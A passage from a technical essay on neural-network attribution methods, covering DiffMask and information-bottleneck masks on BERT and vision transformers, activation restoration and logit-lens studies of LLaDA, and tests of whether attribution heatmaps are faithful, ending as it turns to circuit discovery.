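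The probe may drop the hotel at a later layer than the one where BERT rules it out. BERT may have ruled it out at layer 10 and stored that result at the question's position or in the separator, where a classifier that reads only the hotel's own states wouldn't find it. The probe may also drop the hotel too early, because a powerful probe can compute the answer before BERT does. The layer also depends on the limit set in training. With a limit of 0.1 nats instead of 1, the probe would have needed stronger evidence before dropping anything, and it would probably have kept the hotel for more layers.

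The probe keeps words from the question up to higher layers than words from the passage, both as inputs and as hidden states. De Cao and colleagues add that even in the higher layers, where the probe masks more than 95% of the tokens, "the original model prediction is almost always kept > 90%". Masking that many leaves at most 19 tokens of the longest inputs they allowed, which had 384. The quoted sentence may mean that BERT still gives the same answer more than 90% of the time, which would be a strong result. But it accompanies a plot of how likely the probe is to keep each kind of token, so it may only mean that the probe keeps the words of the predicted answer with a probability above 90%. That would be less impressive, since a mask can hardly preserve an answer while removing its words.

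When BERT gives a wrong answer, the probe keeps the words of the correct one about 60% of the time. De Cao and colleagues cautiously infer that other candidates still affect the output in these cases. This is reasonable given the limit on the divergence. If the correct answer is a close rival, as "dog" was to "cat" in the earlier example, removing it raises the divergence to 1.18 nats, which exceeds even the limit of 1 nat, so the probe has to keep it. If BERT had started at 0.8 for the wrong answer and 0.2 for the correct one, the divergence would be 0.43 nats and the probe could drop the correct answer. But part of the 60% has more mundane explanations. For example, the wrong answer "Stanford" shares a word with the correct "Stanford University", and the probe keeps that word anyway. It would also help to know how often the probe keeps a plausible wrong candidate when BERT is right.

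Unlike the input masks, the state masks show that states in layers 2 and 3 are harder to drop than the embeddings and the states of layer 1. De Cao and colleagues relate this to a finding by Voita, Sennrich and Titov that frequent words such as determiners accumulate information about their context. The word "the" may therefore be unnecessary as an input even when its state at layer 3 is needed. After layer 3, the share of dispensable states grows gradually, and it exceeds half beyond layer 9. The masks keep the separators' states in every layer except the last, which De Cao and colleagues relate to the separators' role in marking where the question and the passage end.

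### A noise bottleneck after each layer

IBA's noise gates can also go into any layer of BERT, as Jiang, Tang, Xin and Lin show in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*. They fine-tuned BERT for each task, then optimised the gates separately for every text, much as Schulz and colleagues do for images. A token's score is the sum of the bits that pass at its position.

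To evaluate the scores, they removed the highest-scored tokens from the input and measured how much the target class's probability fell in the original model without the bottleneck. The table shows the drop after removing the top 11% of tokens. The bottleneck was after layer 9 (layer 10 for RTE). The task in MNLI and RTE is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the task in AG News is to identify a news article's topic. IMDB contains film reviews. MNLI has two test sets, one with the same text genres as the training data and one with new genres.

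| Dataset | Noise bottleneck | Integrated gradients | LIME | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.229 | 0.090 | 0.038 | 0.011 |
| MNLI, same genres | 0.374 | 0.226 | 0.244 | 0.106 |
| MNLI, new genres | 0.367 | 0.233 | 0.260 | 0.106 |
| RTE | 0.059 | 0.043 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| AG News | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.008 |

The bottleneck does clearly better than LIME and integrated gradients on IMDB and MNLI, and slightly better on RTE, which has only 277 test examples. On AG News it does worse than both. All the drops there are tiny, probably because a news article contains many words that indicate its topic, and plenty remain after a ninth of the words are removed. Memory limits also restricted LIME to 100 altered copies per text and integrated gradients to 10 steps, whereas De Cao and colleagues used 500 steps for integrated gradients in their digit-counting test. Some of the bottleneck's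 lead on IMDB and MNLI may therefore come from weak baselines.

To compare layers, Jiang and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 random IMDB reviews with the bottleneck after each of the 12 layers. In general, the probability fell further the earlier they inserted the bottleneck. The exceptions were layers 8 and 9, the only ones where it fell further than at layer 1. In one review, "liked" and "intrigued" had the highest scores in most layers, especially layer 9. In an MNLI example labelled as a contradiction, "never" stood out from layer 7 on.

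They explain the layer 1 result by noting that tokens there are still distinct, so the bottleneck may capture each word's sentiment. For layers 8 and 9, they cite experiments by Xin and colleagues in which stopping BERT at layer 8 or 9 gave results not much worse than running it to the end. They conclude that these layers encode the most important information for the prediction.

I don't think the test supports quite that much. It uses scores for positions in a layer to delete words from the input, so it favors layers where the evidence from a word is still at that word's position. In the small transformer from the start of this discussion, layer 3 contains the finished prediction, but a bottleneck there would score only the start marker and couldn't rank the words. A layer can therefore do badly on this test because the information has moved, and the general decline with depth is roughly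 what I would expect. The recovery at layers 8 and 9 is more surprising. Early stopping doesn't explain it well, since a classifier that stops early normally reads the start marker, while the test depends on the other positions. The test used only one dataset and 1,000 reviews, so the recovery may also be specific to the fine-tuned model.

Other work treats the layer as a setting to tune. Wang and colleagues found that M2IB, their bottleneck for pairs of images and captions, works badly if placed too early, because the model hasn't yet formed informative features, and has little effect if placed too late. Deeper layers usually did better in their search. Huang and colleagues then placed TIB's bottleneck at the ninth layer because M2IB had used it. The ninth layer recurs in these papers partly because people copy it, so its recurrence isn't independent evidence that models decide there.

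*From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) builds bottlenecks into a vision transformer during training, at the points where attention writes its results into each patch's vector. Researchers can then measure the information that attention passes on under the conditions the model was trained in, so unfamiliar noise is not a concern. Like rationale models, though, this method can't explain an existing network.

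### Evidence from newer models

BERT is small and old by current standards, and nobody seems to have repeated DiffMask's layer-by-layer analysis on a current language model. The closest work is by Arora and colleagues, whose Matryoshka attribution learns masks for models up to Llama 3.1 8B. In some of their experiments the mask has a separate score for every neuron at every token position, which is finer than DiffMask's one gate per state. But the method learns a single set of scores for a whole dataset, and they leave predicting scores for individual examples to future work. For subtraction, addition and calculating with months, the mask ranks the same two attention heads highly, one in layer 15 and one in layer 16. This locates parts that matter for a type of task, but it doesn't show at which layer the answer to a particular prompt forms.

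For layers, researchers have mostly used other techniques. Activation restoration is the most similar to masking states. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, applied it to LLaDA-8B, which learns to fill in hidden words as BERT does. Take a fact such as "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris". In the clean run they hide only "Paris", and the model can fill it in. In the corrupted run they hide "Eiffel Tower" as well, and it can't. They then repeat the corrupted run with some internal states copied from the clean one, and measure

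IE = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

where each p is the probability of the right answer. If it is 0.8 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.45 after restoration, IE is 0.5, so the copied states bring back half of the difference.

Like a state mask, restoration tests whether a few states suffice when something else replaces the rest. DiffMask replaces them all with the same learned vector, while restoration uses states that the model computes for an input with blanks. LLaDA was trained extensively on such inputs.

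When Guo and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at a time, they saw two peaks, one at layers 0 to 8 and one at layers 18 to 25. Restoring one layer at a time gave a different picture. Only the attention in layer 0 had a large effect, and no layer's MLP, the small network that transforms each position separately, contributed more than about 0.03. They regard the late peak as an artefact of adding up many small effects, and describe the late layers as a conduit for a fact that the model has already retrieved. The early layers work only in combination:

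| Restored parts | IE |
|---|---|
| Attention in layer 0 | 0.238 |
| MLP in layer 0 | −0.015 |
| MLPs in layers 1 to 8 | 0.781 |
| Attention in layer 0 and MLPs in layers 1 to 8 | 0.943 |
| Everything in layers 0 to 8 | 0.936 |

Restoring each of the eight MLPs alone has an effect of at most 0.03, which would add up to no more than 0.24, but restoring them together has an effect of 0.781. Restoring one part at a time underrates parts that depend on each other, much as removing one word at a time underrates words that duplicate each other. Small single-layer effects therefore aren't a reason to dismiss the late peak, since the early MLPs have small effects too. The better argument for the early block is that restoring it recovers almost the whole answer.

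Guo and colleagues then let the subject's words attend only to the words that express the relation ("is in"). This preserved 84% of the effect of layer 0's attention. So LLaDA combines "Eiffel Tower" with the relation in its first layer. A model that reads only from left to right can't do this, because "is in" comes after the subject. According to Guo and colleagues, such models first gather general facts at the subject and select the relevant one later, at the position that produces the answer. The layers that matter therefore depend on the direction in which a model reads as well as its size.

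The logit lens gives a very different estimate of where LLaDA's predictions settle. This technique feeds a hidden state from a middle layer directly into the model's output layer to see which word the model would predict if it stopped there. Using it, *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) finds that only layers from 26 upwards help form LLaDA's predictions. In the smaller diffusion model MDLM, all layers contribute, and the prediction settles gradually. For large models, the paper reports sharp transitions at particular layers.

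One study of LLaDA locates the lookup of a fact in layers 0 to 8, and another finds no readable prediction before layer 26. These results are compatible because the subject's state can hold a fact early on in a form that the output layer can't read, and later layers can carry it to the blank and convert it into a readable form. The studies also used different prompts. Saying that "LLaDA decides at layer 26" would leave out most of what the restoration experiment found.

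A third approach is to delete parts of a network. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) removes one middle block at a time from a diffusion language model. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, averaged 60.9%, compared with 70.0% for the full model. The test had only ten problems, so the average loss was less than one problem. The paper concludes that the computation is spread over the blocks. The exception is the first attention step, whose removal did disproportionate damage. This fits the role that Guo and colleagues found for attention in layer 0, although ten problems are weak evidence.

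### The shape of the states

Some researchers look for the decision in the geometry of the hidden states, without replacing any of them. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) measures the intrinsic dimension of the states in 28 openly available models as they answer multiple-choice questions. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a set of points. A curled sheet of paper sits in three-dimensional space but has an intrinsic dimension of 2.

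One of their three estimators compares each state's distance to its nearest neighbour with the distance to its second nearest. Let μ be the ratio of the larger distance to the smaller one, and F(μ) the share of states with a ratio up to μ. Then

d = −ln(1 − F(μ)) / ln μ

If half of the states have a ratio below 1.07, d is 0.693/0.068, or about 10. In spaces with more dimensions, the two nearest neighbours tend to be almost equally far away, so the ratios are closer to 1 and d is higher.

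The estimated dimension was mostly between 5 and 37, although the states have between 768 and 4,096 numbers. In the MLP outputs, the dimension rises through the early layers, peaks in the middle and then falls. Joshi and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the last token of each prompt, and accuracy typically jumped just after the peak. The peak tended to come earlier in the stack in larger models.

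They state that this evidence is correlational. The pattern is also sharp on COPA, which tests causal reasoning, but flatter on science questions from MMLU. On arithmetic, accuracy in the larger Pythia models started to rise after the dimension had reached a minimum instead of a peak. Because the marker can be a maximum or a minimum depending on the task, it is hard to use to find the layer where a new model settles its decision.

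*Layer by Layer* (2025) trains classifiers on the states of each layer and finds that the training objective affects which layers have the most useful states. In most vision transformers, accuracy increases up to the last layers. The middle layers are best in language models that predict the next token and in AIM, a vision model that predicts image patches in order. BERT learned by filling in blanks, so the 2020 results on BERT don't reliably show at what depth the answer would be settled in a next-token model.

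### What "the layer where it decides" can mean

Suppose a classifier has four layers, which add fixed amounts of 4, −1, −4 and 2 to a running total. The label is positive if the final total is above zero.

| Layer | Points added | Total so far | Final total without this layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | −3 |
| 2 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | −4 | −1 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

The total is positive after layer 1, negative after layer 3 and positive again after layer 4, so the logit lens would show the prediction settling on its final label at layer 4. Layer 1 supplied the most evidence for that label, and removing either layer 1 or layer 4 reverses it. None of these facts identifies a layer where the decision takes place. Locating the decision is even harder in real networks, where each layer's input depends on the earlier layers' outputs. Removing layer 1 would then also change what layers 2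 to 4 add.

Saying that a layer "settles the decision" is useful only together with the experiment behind the claim. In the Broncos question, a small classifier that reads BERT's states at "Santa Clara Marriott" predicts by layer 16 that replacing these words in the input will hardly change the answer. This result shows only what can be predicted from the states. BERT may still use the hotel after layer 16, and the layers above may do more than pass the answer on. Stanford University may also have been the leading answer from early on, even though the hotel had not yet been ruled out.

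For some decisions, one can test directly by which layer an input has had its effect. The test runs BERT on the same question about the Panthers, who practised at the San Jose State facility, and saves the states at the question's words. It then runs the original question and, at layer ℓ, replaces the states at those words with the saved ones. If ℓ is early enough, the answer should change to the San Jose facility. From some layer on, it should stay at Stanford University, because the other positions already contain the information they need from the question. The layer at which the answer stops changing would show when the question has had its effect, without relying on a trained probe or a learned replacement vector.

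## Testing whether a mask is faithful to the model

Swapping one question's states for another's shows what BERT does with a single input. Comparing explanation methods over thousands of inputs requires scores that a program can compute. Nobody knows the correct attribution for a large network, so every score measures a property that should correlate with correctness, and a method can sometimes score highly without describing the model correctly.

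### Removing the highest or the lowest scores first

The most common test is degradation. Schulz and colleagues cut each image into tiles, add up the heatmap's values in each tile, and replace the tiles one at a time with a constant value, starting with the highest-scored. Researchers call this order "most relevant first", or MoRF. After each replacement they run the network again and record the probability of the target class, which should fall quickly if the heatmap is good.

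Small changes can alter a neural network's prediction even when they remove no meaningful evidence, so a method can do well on MoRF by finding fragile tiles instead of informative ones. Ancona and colleagues therefore proposed adding a second test, LeRF, that removes the lowest-scored tiles first. In this test, the probability should stay high for as long as possible, which favours methods that find areas sufficient for the prediction. Schulz and colleagues rescale the probability so that 1 is the network's usual confidence and 0 is its output on fully degraded pictures. Their score is the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves, which is 0 for random heatmaps.

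Many papers use "deletion" for MoRF and "insertion" for starting from a blank input and adding the highest-scored parts first. *READ* (2026), a paper on explaining video models, points out that insertion and LeRF leave the same regions visible. For example, removing the lowest-scored 70% of a video leaves the same 30% that insertion adds first.

Masks that keep a minimal sufficient subset are at a disadvantage under MoRF. In the additive classifier, suppose a mask gives "wonderful" a score of 1 and the other six words a score of 0, with ties broken at random. The average probability during LeRF is 0.90 for this mask and 0.92 for a heatmap that ranks both adjectives above the other words. During MoRF it is 0.73 for the mask and 0.56 for the heatmap, because "excellent" usually keeps the probability high for a while after "wonderful" is removed. The area between the curves is therefore 0.18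 for the mask and 0.36 for the heatmap, even though "wonderful" is sufficient.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that deletion scores improve as a heatmap gets sharper and insertion scores improve as it spreads out. The experiment kept the method the same and changed only its grid size.

The replacement value can even change which attribution method ranks best. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2025) tested more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50 and found that their deletion ranking depended heavily on what replaced the removed pixels. The paper proves that this happens even for a linear model, Σ wᵢxᵢ + c. Setting feature i to zero changes the output by −wᵢxᵢ, so methods that score features by wᵢxᵢ, such as integrated gradients, give the best order. Adding random noise to feature i changes the output by an amount that depends on wᵢ but not on xᵢ, so plain gradients give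 the best order. For example, with weights of 1 and 4 and feature values of 6 and 1, the first feature matters more under zeroing (6 against 4) and the second matters more under noise (4 against 1).

Insertion ranked methods more consistently across 11 replacement values. But 80% of its score came from images unlike the training data, because the test starts from a blank image. The ranking may therefore be steady because it mostly reflects how quickly each method makes the image resemble the training data again.

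### Random masks and human boxes

Sensitivity-n, also from Ancona and colleagues, uses the sizes of the scores, whereas degradation uses only their order. It sets n randomly chosen pixels to zero, adds up their scores and records how far the class's output drops. After many random draws, it computes the correlation between the sums and the drops. On the additive classifier, with output measured in points, equal scores for the two adjectives give a correlation of 1, while a score of 1 for "wonderful" alone gives 0.65 for every n from 1 to 6.

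When Schulz and colleagues masked single pixels, all the methods scored within the lowest tenth of the scale, so they switched to tiles of 8×8 pixels. Occlusion scores each tile by the drop in output when that tile is removed. The test measures the same drops, so occlusion does perfectly when few tiles are masked. IBA did best on both networks once the masks covered more than about 2,000 pixels.

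Schulz and colleagues ran the bounding-box test, which counts how many of the top-scored pixels fall inside the object's box, only on images where the box covers less than 33% of the area. They had also considered dividing the attribution inside the box by the total attribution, but plain gradients then scored best on ResNet-50 because a few pixels with extreme values dominated the sum.

Comparing a heatmap with the object's bounding box mainly tests plausibility, because the box would be the same for any network, including an untrained one. If a network recognises locomotives by their tracks, a faithful heatmap highlights the tracks and scores badly. An object detector would score very well without using the network. The test still provides some evidence of faithfulness, because a network that classifies most pictures correctly probably uses the object much of the time. But a low score could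 mean either that the heatmap is bad or that the network relies on unexpected features. *Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences* (2025) reports only moderate agreement between IBA's heatmaps and human annotators, which could have either explanation.

### Random weights and retraining

A heatmap that hardly changes when the network's weights do can't be explaining what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues test for this by replacing the weights with random ones, starting at the last layer, and comparing the new heatmap with the original. Schulz and colleagues made the comparison with SSIM, an image similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. Randomizing the final layer lowered SSIM by around 0.4 for IBA and by more than 0.4 for SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and integrated gradients. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation,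 which changes the rules of the backward pass, and from layer-wise relevance propagation stayed similar to the originals even when much of the network was random.

A method that draws random heatmaps passes the weight-randomization check, so only a failure tells us much. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026), which explains neural networks that plan delivery routes, shows why the check is still useful. Averaged over six models, three gradient-based methods were almost equally good at finding the input whose perturbation flips the network's decision, although they highlighted different kinds of input. Comparing trained with randomized weights then showed that part of the saliency in one type of model came from its architecture and not from training, which the perturbation test alone had missed.

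ROAR ("remove and retrain"), from Hooker and colleagues, deals with unfamiliar inputs by training a new network from scratch on the degraded pictures. If accuracy falls, the removed parts contained information that the rest lacked. Retraining takes a lot of computation, and the result describes the new network, not the one being explained. Suppose a method correctly gives "wonderful" a high score and ROAR removes the word from every review. The new classifier can learn to rely on "excellent" wherever both appeared, so accuracy may hardly fall and the correct score looks wrong. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class, much as the position of L2X's single pixel did. Accuracy then stays high, and the method looks worse than it is.

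Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, use a test related to ROAR. They insert one translation model's attribution maps into the attention of a smaller model and measure how much its translations improve. Maps from attention helped more than maps from integrated gradients. But the benefit was strongly related to how easily another transformer could reproduce a map's top scores, so the test may favour maps that resemble attention over faithful ones.

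### IBA against ten other methods

Schulz and colleagues compared IBA with ten other methods on two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The table shows the best-known of them. Grad-CAM weights the last convolutional feature maps by their gradients, and Guided Grad-CAM combines it with guided backpropagation. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Method | ResNet-50, 8×8 tiles | ResNet-50, 14×14 tiles | VGG-16, 8×8 tiles | VGG-16, 14×14 tiles | ResNet-50, boxes | VGG-16, boxes |
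|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA, β = 1/k | 0.573 | 0.573 | 0.581 | 0.583 | 0.606 | 0.566 |
| IBA, β = 10/k | 0.572 | 0.571 | 0.582 | 0.585 | 0.620 | 0.593 |
| Readout Bottleneck | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.490 | 0.536 | 0.484 | 0.437 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.577 | 0.555 | 0.576 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.541 | 0.510 | 0.517 | 0.465 | 0.399 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.491 | 0.515 | 0.460 | 0.493 | 0.388 | 0.373 |
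| SmoothGrad | 0.485 | 0.502 | 0.438 | 0.455 | 0.439 | 0.399 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.424 | 0.420 | 0.453 | 0.372 | 0.396 |
| Occlusion, 14×14 | 0.228 | 0.231 | 0.402 | 0.404 | 0.341 | 0.358 |
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

IBA scores best in five of the six columns and comes narrowly behind Guided Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 with the larger tiles. But its leads in degradation are small, at 0.008 on ResNet-50 and at most 0.027 on VGG-16. Schulz and colleagues chose IBA's settings by a grid search that maximised the degradation score, while the other methods ran with their authors' suggested settings. I wouldn't conclude from a lead of 0.008 that IBA is more faithful than Guided Grad-CAM. On the box test, IBA leads the best other method by 0.152 for both networks, and its settings weren't tuned for that test, but the box test gives the least evidence about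 faithfulness.

The tests also give conflicting results. Guided backpropagation fails the check with random weights, yet on ResNet-50 it scores higher on degradation than integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which pass. A heatmap can therefore score well on degradation even if it barely depends on what the network has learned.

### Vision DiffMask

*VISION DIFFMASK* (Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues, 2023) adapts DiffMask to vision transformers. For a model with 12 layers, it uses 14 small classifiers. Two take the patch embeddings as input, one before and one after the model adds position information, and the other 12 take the hidden states of the layers. As in DiffMask, each classifier also receives the original patch embedding, the gates are multiplied across layers, and a learned vector b, shared by all images, replaces the masked patches. Replacing them with zeros instead would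 amount to inserting black patches, which are still information to the model.

The objective is the same as DiffMask's, but the limit of 0.1 nats is stricter than the 0.5 nats that De Cao and colleagues allowed for sentiment. The stricter limit lets the probability a model gives an answer it is certain of drop to 0.90, instead of 0.61. To explain a new image, the method uses the expected value of each gate and interpolates the patch scores into a pixel map.

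Training may converge or diverge depending on the random starting weights. The model can end up masking the whole picture if the gates start too far closed, or nothing if they start too far open. The settings that worked on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, hid about 30% of the patches at the start.

#### Counting red patches

To test faithfulness, Nalmpantis and colleagues made 3×3 grids in which a random number of patches are red and the rest have six other colours, and trained a vision transformer to count the red ones, which it did with 100% accuracy. They expected a correct explanation to show either all the red patches or all the others, because a single shared vector b replaces every masked patch. If the model doesn't count b as red, the mask has to keep the red patches, and if it does, the mask has to keep the others.

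In the example grids, only Vision DiffMask consistently highlights one of these two sets. Grad-CAM, attention rollout (which multiplies attention weights through the layers) and a relevance-propagation method by Chefer and colleagues each fail on some grids. Nalmpantis and colleagues show this only in pictures, without a score over a test set, whereas De Cao and colleagues measured how far each method was from the correct answer in their digit-counting task.

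The expected answer also comes from the criterion that Vision DiffMask optimises, which is to find the smallest sufficient subset ("any more is not needed" and "any less is not sufficient"). To count the red patches, the transformer must determine which of the nine are red, so it plausibly uses all of them. A method that highlighted every patch would fail this test even though it could be right about what the model used.

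#### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The explained model has 98.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Nalmpantis and colleagues removed patches in both orders and measured the area under the curves for accuracy and for divergence from the original output.

| Measure on CIFAR-10 | Better if | Vision DiffMask | Grad-CAM | Attention rollout | Chefer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least relevant first, divergence | lower | 17.4 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 31.2 |
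| Least relevant first, accuracy | higher | 21.8 | 14.7 | 17.8 | 17.1 |
| Most relevant first, divergence | higher | 39.3 | 43.6 | 23.5 | 50.5 |
| Most relevant first, accuracy | lower | 12.9 | 12.6 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

Vision DiffMask is clearly the best of the four methods when the least relevant patches are removed first, but third when the most relevant are removed first. Nalmpantis and colleagues explain that its scores sharply separate kept patches from dropped ones, but don't meaningfully rank the kept patches. For a picture of an aeroplane, the mask marks the whole plane, while attention rollout concentrates on the fins, so they are removed first. The single-adjective mask showed the same pattern in the additive classifier.

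For ImageNet, they trained their CIFAR-10 explainer for one more epoch, which took 18 hours. They report the explained model's accuracy, 85.49%, but no degradation scores, and only show example heatmaps. The heatmaps mark all the prominent objects in a picture, as expected from a method that preserves the probabilities of all classes. In one CIFAR-10 example, the method keeps the rider as well as the horse.

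### When the test is the training objective

Vision DiffMask is trained to lower the divergence caused by removing low-scoring patches, which is also what the LeRF test measures. Beating other methods on this test shows that the training worked and that the predictor generalises to new pictures, but it adds little evidence that the mask describes how the model reached its output. This objection applies to any learned mask evaluated by sufficiency. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) acknowledges this fairly openly. It calls its noise masks faithful to the masked prediction "by nature", and uses insertion and deletion to test whether they are also faithful to the prediction on the unmasked picture.

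The test is less biased in IBA's favour because IBA's optimisation adds noise to a hidden layer, while the test places constant tiles in the image. These kinds of removal differ enough that IBA could have failed the test.

The most direct case is a method that trains on the tests themselves. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, train a network to output heatmaps with the best possible deletion and insertion scores. Sorting pixels gives gradient descent nothing to follow, since a small change in a score usually leaves the order as it was. So they replace the sorted order with a matrix P of numbers between 0 and 1, in which P[i, j] says how far pixel j belongs at rank i. Adding up the first k rows gives a soft mask of the top k pixels:

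m⁽ᵏ⁾ = Σ P[i, :], for i from 1 to k

They apply these masks to the image, run the frozen classifier on the masked images, and pass the gradient of the average probability back to the explainer. They also rank regions instead of single pixels and vary the grid, partly to reduce "pixel-level shortcut artifacts". Otherwise, the explainer could presumably find scattered pixels that change the output without marking recognisable evidence, which is the same loophole as in MoRF.

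Schinagl and colleagues see this as a strength because it avoids heuristics and optimises attribution quality directly. The disagreement is about what "quality" means. If a heatmap's faithfulness is defined as how well it predicts the output's response to removals, training on removals is right. But labels after removals can't distinguish the additive classifier from the one that stops at the first opinion word, so a test based on them will give an explanation the same score for both.

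Some other methods share this advantage with learned masks. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that Value Zeroing, which scores a token by the effect of zeroing its features, should in theory be the upper bound for deletion and insertion tests that measure changes in probability. As with leave-one-out, this isn't guaranteed when the evidence is redundant. Some researchers also check whether a method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a blank input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods designed to have this property pass trivially, while others are penalised.

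Random rankings don't always score zero. On a benchmark for ranking the components of language models, Arora and colleagues found that a random order scores about 0.25, because the score also covers the range in which half or more of the model is present. They also train their masks to maximise the same difference between output logits that the benchmark measures.

### Answers planted by hand

Building a known answer into the model avoids this circularity, but only in models small enough for someone to know how they work. Training a model on data with a known rule isn't quite enough, since the model may learn a shortcut. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) instead set the weights of 14 graph neural networks by hand. Each network detects one chemical motif in a molecule, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. They checked the networks on millions of real molecules and found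 no errors. The correct explanation is every atom that belongs to any occurrence of the motif.

GNNExplainer, which learns masks, and PGExplainer, which trains a network to predict them, largely failed to beat random scores on most motifs. With the better-behaved of two output functions, integrated gradients ranked every motif atom above all non-motif atoms in every tested molecule for 11 of the 14 networks. GNNExplainer did so for one network and PGExplainer for none.

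Part of the reason is specific to these networks. PGExplainer scores an edge using the final-layer states of the two atoms it connects, and in the handmade networks many of those states are zero, both inside and outside the motif, so it can't distinguish the edges. DiffMask's probe uses the states of all layers and would have more information, but the paper doesn't test it. The definition of a correct answer also penalizes small masks. If a molecule contains the motif twice, one copy is sufficient, but a mask that keeps only that copy misses half of the atoms in the correct answer.

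Integrated gradients has an advantage too, because setting an atom's features to zero in these networks is the same as removing the atom, which makes the method's usual blank input ideal. For one motif, Matuszek and colleagues also built a second network that makes the same predictions with redundant computations. On that network, integrated gradients spread its scores over atoms outside the motif. Matuszek and colleagues strongly caution against using WOMBAT as a leaderboard, since it can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is in trained networks.

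### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Learned masks are especially common for time series such as hospital measurements. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) describes them as more successful on time series than general-purpose methods adapted to such data, like LIME, although the paper itself proposes a learned mask. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) reach a less favourable conclusion in *TIMING*.

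One objection to tests that remove all the highest-scored points at once is that opposing effects can cancel. Suppose that removing one point lowers the predicted probability by 0.3, removing another raises it by 0.3, and removing both leaves it unchanged. A method that correctly finds these two points scores 0, while a method that finds two points worth 0.05 each in the same direction scores 0.1. Cumulative prediction difference (CPD) instead removes points one at a time and adds up the absolute changes in all class probabilities after each removal.

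The results below are for a network that predicts deaths in MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records. The first two measures are taken after removing 20% of the points, and CPD covers the first 50 removals. Extrmask learns the replacement values together with the mask, and ContraLSP also uses sparse gates.

| Method | Share of predictions kept (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness × 100 (higher is better) | CPD (higher is better) |
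|---|---|---|---|
| Extrmask | 0.932 | 23.37 | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 0.921 | 12.69 | 0.013 |
| Dynamask | 0.974 | 1.63 | 0.052 |
| TimeX++ | 0.987 | −0.94 | 0.027 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.974 | 0.12 | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 0.975 | 0.44 | 0.366 |

Extrmask and ContraLSP win easily on the standard measures but lose on CPD. Jang and colleagues explain that such masks tend to give zero importance to points that count against the prediction. They also found that integrated gradients can do very well on a standard measure when the signs of its scores are kept. After they removed 10% of the points, predictions stayed the same in only 85.5% of cases for signed integrated gradients, compared with 93.0% for Extrmask. The learned masks may therefore lead on the standard measures largely because they choose points that push the prediction in the same direction.

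The dispute isn't settled, because Jang and colleagues designed both CPD and the method that scores best on it. They also concede that a method can inflate its CPD score by alternating between points with opposite effects. The learned masks did better than integrated gradients on Switch-Feature, a synthetic dataset where the important points are known. ContraLSP had an average precision of 0.970 and a recall of 0.851, compared with 0.918 and 0.433 for integrated gradients. But on the other synthetic dataset, the learned mask Extrmask had a recall of only 0.012.

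*Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) reports that the scores of two learned masks, DynaMask and ExtremalMask, vary much less from one time step to the next than those of other methods. Smooth scores are easier for a doctor to read, but DynaMask's training objective includes a term for smoothness, which partly explains this result.

WOMBAT is the closest of these to an independent comparison, because Matuszek and colleagues don't promote an explainer of their own. For language, Nourbakhsh and colleagues compared eight methods in 2026, including attention, integrated gradients and Value Zeroing, but none of them was a learned mask.

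## How masking inputs and states differs from finding circuits

Even a perfectly faithful mask identifies only words, patches or positions. It can show that BERT needed the state at "Stanford University" in some layer, but not which parts of BERT produced or used that state. Circuit discovery looks for those parts by treating a trained network as a graph whose nodes are components such as MLPs and attention heads. Each attention step consists of several heads, which mix positions in parallel with their own weights. An edge connects two components if the later one uses the earlier one's output. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that carries out a task, such as completing one type of sentence. To find a circuit, researchers replace the output of a component or an edge, measure how much the model's answers change, and keep the parts that make a difference. They then replace the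 outputs of all the other parts at once and check that the model still does the task.

### Four differences

| | Masks over inputs and states | Circuit discovery |
|---|---|---|
| What the method removes | A token, or the state at one position in one layer | An attention head, an MLP, a connection or a weight |
| What one result covers | One input | A whole task |
| What replaces the removed part | A neutral value, such as a learned vector or noise | Usually the part's activation on a contrasting input |
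| What the result is evidence for | Which information mattered, and where the model held it | Which parts computed with that information |

Each component of a transformer adds its output to the hidden state at each position, so a hidden state is a running total. The language model GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP. Together with the input embedding, they contribute 157 terms to the final state at a position. Masking a state removes all the terms added so far at one position, while removing a head removes a single term at every position.

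A network like DiffMask's probe trains on a whole dataset but still outputs a different mask for each sentence. A circuit stays the same for every sentence in the task, so its faithfulness is an average. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) defines it for a model M and a circuit C as

F(M, C) = E[ F(M, C, X, Y) ]

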